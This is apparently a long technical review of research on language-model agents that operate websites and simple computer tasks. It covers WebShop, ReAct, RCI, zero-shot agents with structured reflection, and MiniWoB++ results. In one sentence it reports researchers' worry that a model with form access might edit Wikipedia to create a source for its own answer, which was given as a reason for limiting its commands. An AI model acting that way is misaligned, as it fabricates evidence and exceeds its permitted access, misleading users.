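With one example and no thoughts, PaLM succeeded on 30.1% of the 500 test instructions, about the same as the agents trained on over a thousand recordings. With thoughts, it succeeded on 40.0%, and its score was 66.6, compared with 62.4 for the best trained agent. A gain of about ten points on 500 instructions is too large to be due to chance. The researchers found that thoughts helped the model connect a customer's wording with the messy names of products and options. PaLM's success rate was still well below the skilled shoppers' 59.6%, and the researchers noted that people explored more products and rewrote their queries more often.

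This was good evidence that a prompt could replace training on the task, but it does not show that prompting is better for a given model, because PaLM was far larger than the models that Yao and colleagues had fine-tuned. Yao, Zhao and colleagues compared the methods more directly on HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions with three Wikipedia commands (`search`, `lookup` and `finish`). They fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful attempts by the prompted agent. The fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every method of prompting the 540-billion-parameter one. With prompting alone, ReAct did worse than the other prompting methods on the smaller models, because they struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples.

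The result also changes the interpretation of WebGPT, for which Nakano and colleagues had collected demonstrations partly because GPT-3 did not know their command format. PaLM learned WebShop's format from one example. The systems differ in many ways, but a format with two kinds of action is evidently small enough to teach in a prompt.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questioned why ReAct worked. It examined ALFWorld, a text game about household chores where ReAct had also beaten trained agents, and found that success depended mainly on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Small changes such as synonyms could spoil the results. The paper concluded that interleaving thoughts with actions was not the source of the benefit. That finding concerns ALFWorld, and on WebShop the versions with and without thoughts followed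 the same shopping procedure, so the ten-point gain there still needs explaining. But every WebShop task follows the same sequence of searching, choosing and buying, so one example resembles all the others. This makes WebShop easy for one-shot prompting and a poor test of how an agent would do on an unfamiliar kind of task.

### WebShop scores in 2026

Researchers still use WebShop, now mostly to compare training methods, and its commands have hardly changed. *ZeroHero* (2026), a study of training small agents, gives its agents the commands `search[...]` and `click[...]` and prompts them to explain each action briefly before taking it, much as ReAct did.

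Fine-tuned models score highest. *TAPO* (2026) reports 77.9% success for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model, after reinforcement learning on the task, and 71.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Prompted models have done much worse in the same kind of comparison. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) lists success rates of 23.7% for GPT-4o and 35.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both below PaLM's 2022 result.

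These models don't necessarily understand shopping less well than PaLM did. GPT-4o's average score was 31.8, while the fixed rule of buying the first result had scored 45.6 in the original tests. An agent that buys nothing gets no reward, so many of GPT-4o's attempts probably ended without a purchase. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system that automatically revises an agent's harness, shows how this can happen. In its early WebShop runs, agents mostly failed by rewriting their queries or moving between pages of results without ever deciding to buy. Prompt rules and warnings about repeated searches reduced these loops. Another 17% of failures came from errors in matching colours, such as treating "wine" as incompatible with "red", and a tool added to fix this did not help.

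Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Depth Before Breadth* stops attempts after 15 turns, and *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses 128 test tasks instead of the original 500. The 77.9% result therefore does not establish that a small model shops better than skilled people, although the gap that Yao and colleagues measured in 2022 has probably closed. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do with prompting alone, since both models are much older. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that training can make a very small model effective on a fixed task with few commands.

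### What the commands made easy

With short commands, neither agent had to find anything on a screen, which eliminated most of the grounding problem. WebShop provided product images, but when Yao and colleagues removed them, the imitation agent's success rate fell only from 29.0% to 28.4%.

A fixed list of buttons also let the researchers use models that could not write mouse commands. BERT does not generate text, but it could rank every button on a page and select one. The selected action was always valid, but not necessarily sensible. Some current harnesses keep the same advantage for models that do write text. For example, one of the prompts in *ZeroHero* lists everything the agent can do on the current page.

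The most skilled human shoppers visited 11.3 pages on average, while the agent trained with reinforcement learning visited fewer than five. On Amazon, the trained agents took less than eight seconds per attempt, and people took more than 13 minutes. The agents were faster partly because they looked at fewer pages, which also made them fail more often, and partly because a command that loads a page directly is faster than reading, scrolling and clicking. Short attempts also help reinforcement learning, because the agent reaches a reward after fewer choices and can practise many more times.

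Yao and colleagues also argued that "search" and "choose" would transfer better to real sites than mouse clicks and keystrokes, which they considered low-level actions with little meaning of their own. Humphreys and colleagues expected mouse and keyboard skills to transfer better. Both could be right about different kinds of transfer. Almost any shop involves searching for a product and choosing it, while a mouse also works in programs that have nothing to search for or buy.

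### What the commands ruled out

WebGPT could read web pages, but the only text it could send to the outside world was a Bing query. It could not fill in forms, so it could not search within a site, log in, post a comment or book a table. This limit was partly deliberate, because Nakano and colleagues worried that a model with access to forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer.

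WebShop's agents could only buy one product. They could not order two different items, apply a discount code, sort by price or return a purchase. Later shopping benchmarks cover some of what was missing. *AgenticShop* (2026) describes tests that involve finding discounts, qualifying for free shipping, comparing several shops and managing accounts and wishlists. These tasks can be much harder than finding a product, so a high WebShop score is little evidence of how well an agent would do them. In *ShopGym* (2026), GPT-5, working as a web agent on real shops, found an exactly specified product every time. It passed 72.7% of tasks overall, but only 60.4% of the long tasks and 11.1% of those about shipping policies.

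Neither system could drag an object, select text, draw, or use a program outside its browser or store, so even a better model could not have renamed a file or corrected a spreadsheet. The observations were narrow too. Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *From Pixels to UI Actions* that researchers had often combined custom actions with text taken from a page's code, which is not always available. They instead trained an agent to work from screenshots with general mouse and keyboard actions.

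Kim and colleagues were therefore right that these commands were limited in scope. But the limits came from the harness, and a programmer could add a command for discount codes or returns without changing the model. The important questions are how many such commands people would need to write for all the software in ordinary use, and who would write them. For a search engine and a shop, ten commands or fewer were enough to be useful.

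ReAct had already shown that a prompted model could use custom commands without fine-tuning. None of these projects had tried a prompted model with keyboard and mouse actions.

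## March 2023: prompting a language model to click and type

In March 2023, Kim and colleagues reported that a prompted language model could click and type to complete most of the MiniWoB++ tasks they tried. They did not train it on the benchmark. They used OpenAI's models, mainly gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, and usually put two or three worked examples of the task in the prompt.

### The argument against custom commands

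Kim and colleagues argued against custom commands in an appendix on earlier work. They criticized WebGPT and WebShop for their limited scope, and objected to systems that let a model call external tools because someone has to engineer each tool by hand. Most programs already accept keyboard and mouse input, so an agent that uses it should not need new commands for each program.

The point about scope holds for both systems, but the one about engineering is harder to assess because someone also has to write a prompted agent's instructions and examples. Kim and colleagues compared their prompted agent with trained ones. They did not run it on WebShop or give the same model custom commands on MiniWoB++, so their experiments do not compare clicking with custom commands.

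### Recursive Criticism and Improvement

Kim and colleagues called their prompting method Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI). One model writes an answer, is prompted to find problems with it, and is then prompted to write a better one.

They illustrate this with a school maths problem. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice as much as the two of them together. The task is to find how much all three earn in total. The model first answered $30,000, which is the mother's income alone. When asked to find problems with this answer, it wrote that the total should include all three people, and then gave the correct answer, $45,000.

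This is explicit RCI, in which the model writes out its criticism before trying again. If *x* is the problem and *y*₀ is the first answer, the model samples a critique *c* and then a new answer *y*₁:

*c* ~ π(*c* | *x*, *y*₀)

*y*₁ ~ π(*y* | *x*, *y*₀, *c*)

Implicit RCI leaves out the critique and prompts the model to update its answer based on specified information, such as the current web page.

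### Three kinds of grounding

An action can be useless for the task, refer to something that is not on the page, or be in a form the harness cannot execute. Kim and colleagues treated these as separate problems and applied RCI to each.

Task grounding makes the action fit the task. The model writes a plan for the whole task, criticises it once and rewrites it. It then uses the plan and its past actions to choose each action.

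State grounding fits the action to the current page. If the task is to forward an email from Bob, the plan may include clicking on Bob's email, and the model then has to find the matching heading in the HTML. It does this with one round of implicit RCI. Kim and colleagues found that further rounds did not change the success rate.

Agent grounding puts the action into a form that the harness accepts. If the action does not match a permitted pattern, the model receives a prompt to correct the mismatch. The model gets up to three tries, and if the action is still invalid, the attempt fails.

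The prompt defines five permitted actions:

| Action | What it does |
|---|---|
| `type` and some text | Types the text. The agent must first click on the input box |
| `press` and a key | Presses Enter, Backspace or one of the four arrow keys |
| `clickoption` and an XPath | Clicks an option in a list |
| `movemouse` and an XPath | Moves the mouse over an element |
| `clickxpath` and an XPath | Clicks an element |

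Kim and colleagues wrote these as regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The pattern for a click is `clickxpath\s.{1,}$`, which matches the word "clickxpath" followed by a space and at least one more character. It checks only the form of the action, so an action with the address of a button that does not exist would also match.

This list is shorter than WebGPT's list of ten commands but more general, because `type` accepts any text and `clickxpath` can click any element on any page.

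### Deleting a ".rb" file

One MiniWoB++ task shows a simulated Unix terminal and asks the agent to delete a file whose name ends in ".rb". The instruction does not give the full name. Kim and colleagues show how the model handled it:

| Stage | What the model produced |
|---|---|
| First plan | Type `rm [filename]` to delete the file, then press Enter |
| Critique | The plan does not give the file's name, and the agent cannot delete the file without it |
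| Improved plan | Type `ls` to list the files, then type `rm [filename]`, pressing Enter after each command |
| Task grounding, after running `ls` | Type `rm [filename]` |
| State grounding | Type `rm code.rb` |
| Agent grounding | `type "rm code.rb"` |

The critique added the missing step, and state grounding supplied the file name once the page listed the files. The agent completed this task every time, while Humphreys and colleagues' CC-Net never did. The language model probably had an advantage because its general training included text about Unix commands.

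The example also blurs the contrast between typing and custom commands, because the agent succeeded by typing two short commands that programmers had written to list and delete files.

State grounding could also correct small slips. In one task, the agent had to reply to an email with the text "Vel id at.", and the model left off the full stop when it took the action from its plan, but state grounding restored it. The step sometimes made a good action worse, though. When the task was to close a dialog box by clicking the "x", the plan named the right button but state grounding changed it to "OK", so Kim and colleagues left the step out for that task.

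### Results on MiniWoB++

Kim and colleagues chose 55 tasks, mostly ones used to test earlier agents. They reported an average success rate of 94%, using GPT-4 on some tasks and gpt-3.5-turbo on the rest. Their detailed results give scores for 54 tasks, which average 90.6% with gpt-3.5-turbo alone and 94.0% with the GPT-4 results included. GPT-4 did better on all nine tasks where the two sets of scores differ.

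Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, report the same two averages for RCI, and 93.5% for both CC-Net and people. The prompted agent therefore scored slightly below people with the weaker model and slightly above them with some help from GPT-4.

Scores differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the table below, the GPT-4 column repeats the gpt-3.5-turbo score wherever Kim and colleagues did not use GPT-4. WebN-T5 is Gur and colleagues' fine-tuned language model.

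| Task | RCI, gpt-3.5-turbo | RCI, some GPT-4 | WebN-T5 | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file in a terminal | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| Select items from a scrolling list | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 94 | 94 | 22 | 71 |
| Find a link among several tabs | 74 | 100 | 18 | 98 |
| Find a link inside folded sections | 62 | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| Log in despite a pop-up | 68 | 68 | 72 | 100 |
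| Choose an autocomplete suggestion | 58 | 58 | 22 | 100 |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 56 | 56 | 48 | 83 |
| Count shapes | 40 | 40 | 41 | 85 |
| Guess a number | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Kim and colleagues reported that their agent scored 41% higher than WebN-T5, apparently meaning percentage points. Of the systems they compared, only the full version of CC-Net did better than their agent. They considered the comparison with CC-Net unfair because it chose its text from a prepared list, while their model had to write its own. They reported that their agent beat a version of CC-Net without the list by 6%.

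They also compared their agent with the best earlier score on each task, whichever agent had achieved it. Their agent scored 37 points higher than the best supervised learning results, 27 points higher than the best reinforcement learning results, and less than one point higher than the best results from combining the two methods.

The biggest change was in the number of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 120 times fewer than WebN-T5 and 11,000 times fewer than CC-Net. These figures leave out the general training of OpenAI's models, which used far more data than either earlier agent. But OpenAI had already done that training, and someone adding a new task had to write only a couple of examples.

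### Removing parts of the method

Kim and colleagues removed each of the three kinds of grounding in turn, using gpt-3.5-turbo on nine tasks of varying difficulty. All three contributed almost equally to the overall success rate. Without agent grounding, success on the easy tasks fell by 60%, which shows that the model often chose a sensible action but wrote it in the wrong form. Planning helped most on long tasks such as ticking many boxes.

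The test of task grounding removed the whole plan, including its critique, so it shows that planning helped but not that the model improved its plans by criticising them.

Furuta and colleagues separated the two. They kept the plan and varied how many times gpt-3.5-turbo criticised it. With three rounds of implicit RCI in each case, the success rates were:

| Task | No critique | One critique | Two critiques |
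|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 100 | 87 | 87 |
| Tick checkboxes | 87 | 97 | 94 |
| Close a dialog box | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Click a link | 98 | 89 | 91 |
| Choose an option | 79 | 56 | 73 |
| Select from a scrolling list | 84 | 78 | 85 |
| Average | 91 | 85 | 88 |

One critique, the number that Kim and colleagues recommended, improved one task and made four worse. The drop on the "choose an option" task is unlikely to be due to chance, because success was between 41% and 56% in all four settings with one critique and at least 77% in all four without any. The first plan is usually right on simple tasks like these. A critique may help more on tasks like the terminal one, where the first plan lacked a necessary step.

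Kim and colleagues also compared gpt-3.5-turbo with two earlier OpenAI models. The original GPT-3 had learned only to continue text, and OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT-3 to follow instructions. gpt-3.5-turbo had also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The models struggled without instruction training. Kim and colleagues thought this might reflect their prompts, because GPT-3 seemed to understand HTML and regular expressions well enough. In slides about the work, they called RLHF "crucial".

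"Without fine-tuning" therefore means without fine-tuning on computer tasks. The method depended on a model that had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also tested RCI on eight sets of reasoning questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 78% to 85%. But the harness compared each answer with the correct one, which a real user would not have, and stopped as soon as the two matched. When the researchers removed this check, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 73%, below the original 78%, and it also fell on six of the other seven sets. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it dropped from 65% to 46%. They said this happened because the model tended to find fault with correct answers.

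Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* and found the same pattern. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when they used the correct answers to stop the loop. Without those answers, two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's score to 74.7% and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%.

Some simple algebra shows why stopping at the right moment matters so much. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the chance that criticism fixes a wrong answer, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. The new accuracy is

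*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

If the loop stops at every correct answer, *s* is zero and accuracy cannot fall. Otherwise, self-criticism helps only if (1 − *a*)*f* is greater than *as*, which is harder to achieve when the first answers are better. A model that is right 90% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Later research has mostly supported this doubt. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), in its review of earlier work, attributes the problem mainly to models' failure to detect errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) tested eight models trained to reason at length on five sets of maths problems, and found that their reflections rarely changed the first answer. Neither finding comes from computer tasks, where the agent can see what its actions did.

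When the model criticised its plan in RCI, it had no new information about whether the plan would work. State grounding gave it the current page, and agent grounding showed it when an action matched no permitted pattern. Huang and colleagues found this kind of outside signal missing in unaided self-correction. Agent grounding also had the clearest benefit in the MiniWoB++ tests. I would guess that much of RCI's success came from these checks and from planning, and less from self-criticism.

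### Where the agent failed

Kim and colleagues describe three main kinds of failure. The first occurred on tasks that need a long plan, such as the number-guessing game. The page gives feedback after every guess, but the model had written its whole plan before its first guess. In the attempt they show, it submitted 1 and then went to type 2 without deleting the 1.

The agent also did badly when it had to reason through several steps. In tic-tac-toe, it did not block an opponent who was one move from winning, and it kept building lines that the opponent had already blocked. In the autocomplete task, it had to enter a word that started with "Se" and ended with "ia". It typed "Se" but could not work out how many times to press the down arrow to reach the right suggestion.

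The remaining failures, such as miscounting shapes, came from its lack of vision.

Pop-ups caused a different difficulty because the model could not plan for an unexpected window. It relied on state grounding to detect the window and close it. Its success rate was 68%, compared with 100% for CC-Net, which had been trained on the task.

### How general was the interface?

The agent could type any text, at least if it was ordinary text. Its clicking was much less like a person's use of a mouse, because the model named an element and software found it. The RCI results are therefore good evidence that a prompted model could decide what to click, but not that it could move a pointer to the right place on the screen.

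The agent could not drag, copy and paste, or press shortcuts such as Ctrl+C, and Kim and colleagues did not test it on tasks that required these actions. CC-Net scored at least 97% on six of the seven dragging tasks. Kim and colleagues expected such actions to be easy to add to the prompt. They may have been right, but new commands would be easy to add to WebShop too. The advantage of a general action is that it needs to be added only once. A drag command would work on any page that allows dragging, while a command for discount codes would help only in shops.

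The choice of tasks also helped the agent. The results omit about half of the 104 tasks that CC-Net had learned, some because their pages were too long for the model. To make others fit, Kim and colleagues limited several email and social media tasks to between three and six messages or posts. On one of these, the agent scored 100% and CC-Net 75%, but CC-Net's score comes from earlier work without this limit, so the comparison is weak evidence of which agent was better.

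The general interface still required manual work. In the examples for a menu task, Kim and colleagues added comments explaining that the agent had to hold the mouse over an item to open it. They found that such comments greatly reduced the number of examples they needed. Writing the examples and comments is much less work than recording thousands of demonstrations, but it requires someone who knows how the menu works.

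### Combining familiar tasks

An agent that can handle open-ended tasks should be able to tick boxes and then enter a password if it can do each separately. Furuta and colleagues tested whether prompted agents can do this with CompWoB, a set of 50 tasks that each join two to eight MiniWoB tasks with phrases such as "and then". They gave the RCI agent examples of the separate tasks but none of the combinations.

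With gpt-3.5-turbo, the agent's success rate fell from 90.6% on the separate tasks to 28.7% on the combined ones. Compounding errors cannot explain a drop this large. An agent with a 90.6% chance of success on each task would complete eight in a row 45% of the time, and most of the combinations had only two or three parts. The agent often left out steps. In one case it had to click button ONE, click button TWO and then tick some boxes, but its plan omitted the first button and included typing into the second.

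GPT-4 raised the success rate to 56.0%, still slightly below the 61.5% scored by HTML-T5++, a much smaller model that Furuta and colleagues had fine-tuned on the separate tasks. When they reversed the wording, asking for one thing "after" another, RCI with GPT-4 scored 43.5%. On average, this change lowered the scores of fine-tuned models more than those of prompted ones.

These results weaken the claim that a few examples had given the agent general skill. Its prompt worked well for tasks that resembled the examples, but much less well for combinations of two such tasks. Fine-tuning had a similar problem, so the results do not show that more demonstrations would have solved it. The gain from GPT-4 suggests that much of the limitation came from the model itself.

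### Cost, limitations and forecast

RCI calls the model several times for each action. To delete the ".rb" file, it makes three calls to write, criticise and improve the plan, then at least two for each of the four actions. That makes 11 calls in all, or up to 23 if every action needs three corrections to its format. Kim and colleagues listed the number of calls among the method's main limitations.

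Kim and colleagues also acknowledged that they had tested few models, that long pages were a problem, and that an agent limited to clicks and typing could not use every website. They noted that HTML alone does not always show how a complicated page works and suggested adding other kinds of input, such as images.

They expected their method to improve as language models did, and GPT-4's results were early evidence for this. They also expected models fine-tuned on computer tasks to do better still, but they argued for prompting because it already worked with very little data.

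A result on the same benchmark soon supported the suggestion about images. *CAAP* (2024) describes a prompted agent that read the page from screenshots alone and succeeded on 94.4% of attempts across 67 types of MiniWoB++ task, with an average of 1.48 demonstrations per type.

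## October 2023: a web agent given no worked examples

Kim and colleagues' agent needed someone to write worked examples for each kind of task. In October 2023, *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that needed no worked examples. Researchers at Google gave PaLM 2, one of the company's language models, the same general instructions for every MiniWoB++ task. If the agent failed, it could restart the task with a correction to its earlier mistake.

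### AdaPlanner, Synapse and the need for examples

Two other prompted agents had already improved on RCI in 2023. In *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its plan as a Python program, which checks after each part of the task that the page is as expected. If a check fails, the model rewrites the plan and the program resumes from that point. The agent succeeded 92.9% of the time on 53 MiniWoB++ tasks, compared with 91.0% for RCI. When the model planned in ordinary language instead of code, success fell from 93% to 66%.

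AdaPlanner used 38 demonstrations written by people and saved 21 of its own successful attempts as further examples. Its designers acknowledged that it still needed expert demonstrations for complex tasks.

*Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) filled the prompt with complete records of successful attempts, after cutting irrelevant parts of each page to fit more records. RCI's harness had a fixed set of examples for each task, while Synapse searched a store of records for the most similar ones. Synapse averaged a 99.2% success rate on 64 tasks with demonstrations from only 48, so it could sometimes do a task using examples from a similar one.

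Li and colleagues objected that relying on carefully chosen examples limits an agent on new tasks. Someone has to know how to do a task before they can write an example of it. Synapse reduces this problem by borrowing examples from similar tasks, but only when its store already contains them.

### Content that was not yet on the screen

Li and colleagues also objected that the earlier agents could see content hidden from a person using the page. On one social media task, a person has to click "more" to reveal some of the options, but the page's HTML lists them from the start. On another task, the HTML includes the contents of closed tabs, so a model that reads it can find a link without opening any tabs, while a person would have to search through them.

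The researchers examined 13 of the harder tasks, all of which should require more than one screen, and found this problem in five. Their own harness showed hidden content only after the agent took the action that reveals it. It did show content further down the page, so the agent never had to scroll and still saw more than a person would.

### A compact page and three kinds of action

The harness shortens each page to a list of its innermost elements, such as buttons and text boxes. For each element, the list gives the ID number, class, text, placeholder, current value and rough position on a 3 by 3 grid. It might show that a button is at the top right, but not its exact coordinates.

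The agent has three types of action:

| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Click an element | `click id=6` |
| Enter text | `enter "text" to id=10` |
| Use special keys | `press ARROWDOWN x N` |

To enter text, the harness clicks the box and then presses the keys one by one. The instructions also let the agent hold Ctrl to select several items, which RCI's list of actions did not allow. As with RCI, the clicks are element-level.

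### Planning one screen at a time

RCI planned the whole task from the first page, so its plan relied on guesses about later pages. Other agents avoided this by calling the model before every action, which is wasteful when the agent only has to tick ten boxes on one page.

Staged planning is a compromise. The prompt asks for every action that the agent can carry out on the current screen and tells the model to leave the rest for later. In symbols, the model produces a group of *k* actions at once:

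(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) ~ π(*a* | *q*, *o*, *m*)

Here *q* is the task, *o* is the current screen and *m* is a list of short summaries of what earlier actions achieved. The model writes these summaries, which replace the old screens because they are much shorter. The harness carries out all *k* actions and then prompts the model for another plan, so the model can add a step it missed, such as clicking "Submit". The harness stops when the model adds no more actions.

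On the task of ticking 5 to 12 boxes, the agent succeeded on its first trial 23 times out of 25. Planning one action per call would have taken 234 planning calls for those successes, but staged planning took 24. On the other long tasks that Li and colleagues measured, staged planning saved between 77% and 86% of planning calls on successful first trials. These figures exclude the calls used to write summaries.

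Planning a whole screen at once works less well when the screen is crowded. In one task, the agent must act on several posts in a social media feed, and each post has several buttons. Its success rate on the first trial was 80% with fewer than ten posts and 40% with ten or more. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Kim and colleagues had limited this task to between three and six posts. The drop was much smaller with simple checkboxes, from 100% to 90% when the agent had to take ten or more actions.

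### Structured reflection

A trial can fail because the agent gets the wrong result, stops too early, returns to an earlier screen, takes an action that changes nothing, or produces an action the harness cannot execute. The harness then gives the model the goal, its screens and actions, and a sentence describing the failure. It prompts the model to identify the earliest critical mistake and a correction, in the form "For action index=A, you should B."

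Reflexion, an earlier method that Li and colleagues drew on, kept one to three notes of this kind in the agent's prompt. Li and colleagues found that notes alone were unreliable. The model could repeat the mistake, fail to get back to the step the note was about, or alternate between wrong actions it had already tried. They therefore had the harness apply the corrections. For each step, it stores the latest correction and a list of clicks the agent may no longer make.

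Suppose an agent has to find the form for changing a delivery address on a shop's website. The site has three menus: "Orders", "Help" and "Account".

| Trial | What the agent does | Model's correction | What the harness stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens "Orders", clicks "Track order" | Step 2: click "Edit order" | Step 2: force "Edit order" |
| 2 | Opens "Orders", clicks "Edit order" | Step 1: open "Help" | Step 1: force "Help"; step 2: cleared |
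| 3 | Opens "Help", clicks "Contact us" | Step 1: open "Account" | Step 1: force "Account", disable "Orders" |
| 4 | Opens "Account", clicks "Addresses" | None needed | – |

On the second trial, the harness repeats the first click and then forces the corrected second click. If the model identifies step 1 as the real mistake, the harness deletes the note for step 2, which concerned a menu the agent will no longer open.

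After the third trial, step 1 already has a correction, so the harness adds the original wrong click, "Orders", to the disabled list by removing its number from the page description. The model can still read the word but has no valid way to click it. If it had suggested "Orders" again, the harness would have ignored the correction and prompted the model for a new plan.

Disabling worked only for clicks, so the agent could still alternate between two wrong pieces of text. Li and colleagues found that adding warnings to the prompt did not help. In rare cases, clearing the later notes also removed the record of a failed route, and the agent tried it again.

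The researchers tested parts of the method on five difficult tasks. The agent did worse when they stopped disabling failed clicks and when they turned off the wider system for managing corrections. Because these tests compare different forms of reflection, they do not show how much better reflection is than trying again with some random variation.

### Results on 43 tasks

Li and colleagues ran each of 43 tasks with 25 random seeds, which change details such as names and the order of items. Ten tasks needed only one action. On these, the agent's success rate was 96.4% on the first trial and 99.6% within three, compared with 99.8% for RCI. The agent scored below 100% on only one of them, which involves clicking on a particular kind of page element. A text box might not count as a "text" element, and an agent given no example has to learn this by failing.

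For longer tasks, the researchers compared agents on the tasks that all of them had attempted. WebN-T5 and CC-Net are the trained agents from 2022.

| Agent | 16 tasks on one screen | 11 tasks on several screens |
|---|---|---|
| WebN-T5 | 60.4 | 31.0 |
| CC-Net | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| RCI | 96.1 | 85.8 |
| AdaPlanner | 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Li and colleagues, first trial | 95.3 | 73.5 |
| Li and colleagues, several trials | 97.3 (three) | 87.3 (five) |

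On tasks that took place on a single screen, leaving out the examples made almost no difference. The screen showed everything the model needed, so it could write all the actions at once. When it had to explore, it did much worse on the first trial. It succeeded 20% of the time on a task that involves finding a result in a simulated search engine, and 36% on a menu task. By the fifth trial, these figures had risen to 72% and 76%.

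The agent's lead over RCI on tasks with several screens, 87.3% to 85.8%, is small enough to be chance. RCI also used a different model, had worked examples and could read some of the hidden content. When the task was to find a link among several tabs, RCI with gpt-3.5-turbo succeeded 74% of the time, and this agent 68% after five trials. Because RCI could read the closed tabs, its higher score is poor evidence that it was better at searching. CC-Net's much larger lead suggests that training on the tasks still helped when an agent had to move between screens.

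### What "zero-shot" covers

On the first trial, the agent was zero-shot, and its published scores average 88.0% over all 43 tasks. This result shows that a prompted model could do most of these tasks without a demonstration.

The average rises to 94.5% by the fifth trial, but these later scores depend on MiniWoB++'s automatic checker as well as the prompt. A harness can detect an unchanged page or an invalid action without the checker, but this one relied on it to detect that the agent had clicked the wrong link. The harness also stopped at the first success, so extra trials could only raise the score. Kim and colleagues had used correct answers in a similar way on maths problems.

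Outside a benchmark, an agent often has no checker and no way to start again, for instance after buying the wrong mug. The first-trial score is the better guide for such tasks. Repeated trials are more realistic for tasks such as finding a setting in a menu, where a wrong click does little harm and the agent can see whether it has reached the right page.

The choice of tasks matters too. Li and colleagues left out tasks that required vision, such as counting shapes, and some that the agent's actions could not handle well, such as entering a date. They also left out the terminal task, because the simulated terminal accepts very few commands and the model tended to write more sophisticated ones. RCI had completed that task every time with the help of examples. Examples can show a model the quirks of a particular program as well as the steps of a task.

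The researchers also designed their prompts using other versions of the same tasks. The instructions contain general advice, such as how to move through a drop-down list with the arrow keys, but no solutions. On the crowded social media task, they changed what the model saw during reflection because the full record would not fit in its input. The agent still needed some manual tailoring to individual tasks, though much less than RCI.

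Li and colleagues described their agent as the first zero-shot design for computer control, as far as they knew. To build up its store of successful attempts, AdaPlanner had already tried some MiniWoB++ tasks without examples, so the larger contribution of Li and colleagues was to do without examples throughout.

Li and colleagues did not include booking a flight in their 43 tasks, and wrote that such end-to-end tasks were still a significant challenge for zero-shot agents. Synapse was the first prompted agent to solve the flight-booking task. Its examples showed the model how to write code that extracts the relevant information from the long page of flights.

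### Later results on MiniWoB

Newer models could do well without worked examples or repeated trials. *WorkArena* (2024) describes a simple agent whose prompt contained one general example of how to format an answer, but none of how to do a task. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 82.9% of the time on 56 MiniWoB tasks. With GPT-3.5, it succeeded 53.6% of the time, whereas RCI had scored 90.6% with a version of GPT-3.5 and worked examples. The comparison is rough because the tasks and harnesses differ, but it suggests that GPT-3.5 needed worked examples much more than GPT-4o did.

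GPT-4o scored only 66.1% on the full set of 125 tasks, which includes many that Li and colleagues excluded. In a separate test, giving the model the positions of elements and letting it click at coordinates raised its score from 68.2% to 72.6%, probably because some MiniWoB tasks require a click at a specific point in a drawing. The same change did not help on *WorkArena*'s own tasks in business software.

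Scores on the full set have since risen slowly. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) lists 69.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of six models. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, April 2026) reports 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same type of agent. Gemini completed 98.8% of attempts at multi-step workflows but only 16.4% of those that required dragging. CC-Net, which had trained on dragging tasks, did far better at them. Gemini's low score on dragging may be due to the harness as well as the model.

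Lù and Reddy also fine-tuned a small open model, with 9 billion parameters, on 2,322 successful attempts at tasks on other websites. Its MiniWoB score rose from 63.2% to 69.0%. The training included no MiniWoB tasks, so the model was still zero-shot on MiniWoB.

Having to aim the mouse greatly affects some models' scores and barely affects others'. In tests using page text, GPT-5 scored 71.5% on MiniWoB and Claude 4 Sonnet 70.7%. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the models only screenshots and made them choose where to click. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 71.7%, but GPT-5 scored 52.3%. In a separate test of clicking on a described element, Claude hit the target 85% of the time and GPT-5 only 26%. The MiniWoB tests used different harnesses, but GPT-5's lower score seems to be partly due to trouble finding the right point on the screen.

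MiniWoB scores are also a poor guide to performance on longer tasks on realistic websites. In the same screenshot tests, the open model Qwen 2.5 VL 72B scored 53.9% on MiniWoB++, slightly above GPT-5. But it completed 15.7% of tasks on WebArena's replica websites, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.

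## 2023 to 2024: prompted models on realistic websites and desktops

By late 2023, prompted agents were completing about nine in ten attempts at the MiniWoB++ tasks that researchers gave them, most of which involve a single small page. WebArena, released in July 2023, and OSWorld, released in April 2024, instead tested agents on full websites and ordinary desktop programs. The best agents in the original tests completed about 14% of tasks on WebArena and 12% on OSWorld. Later models have scored much higher, but the early failures show how much the MiniWoB++ results had depended on simple pages.

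### WebArena

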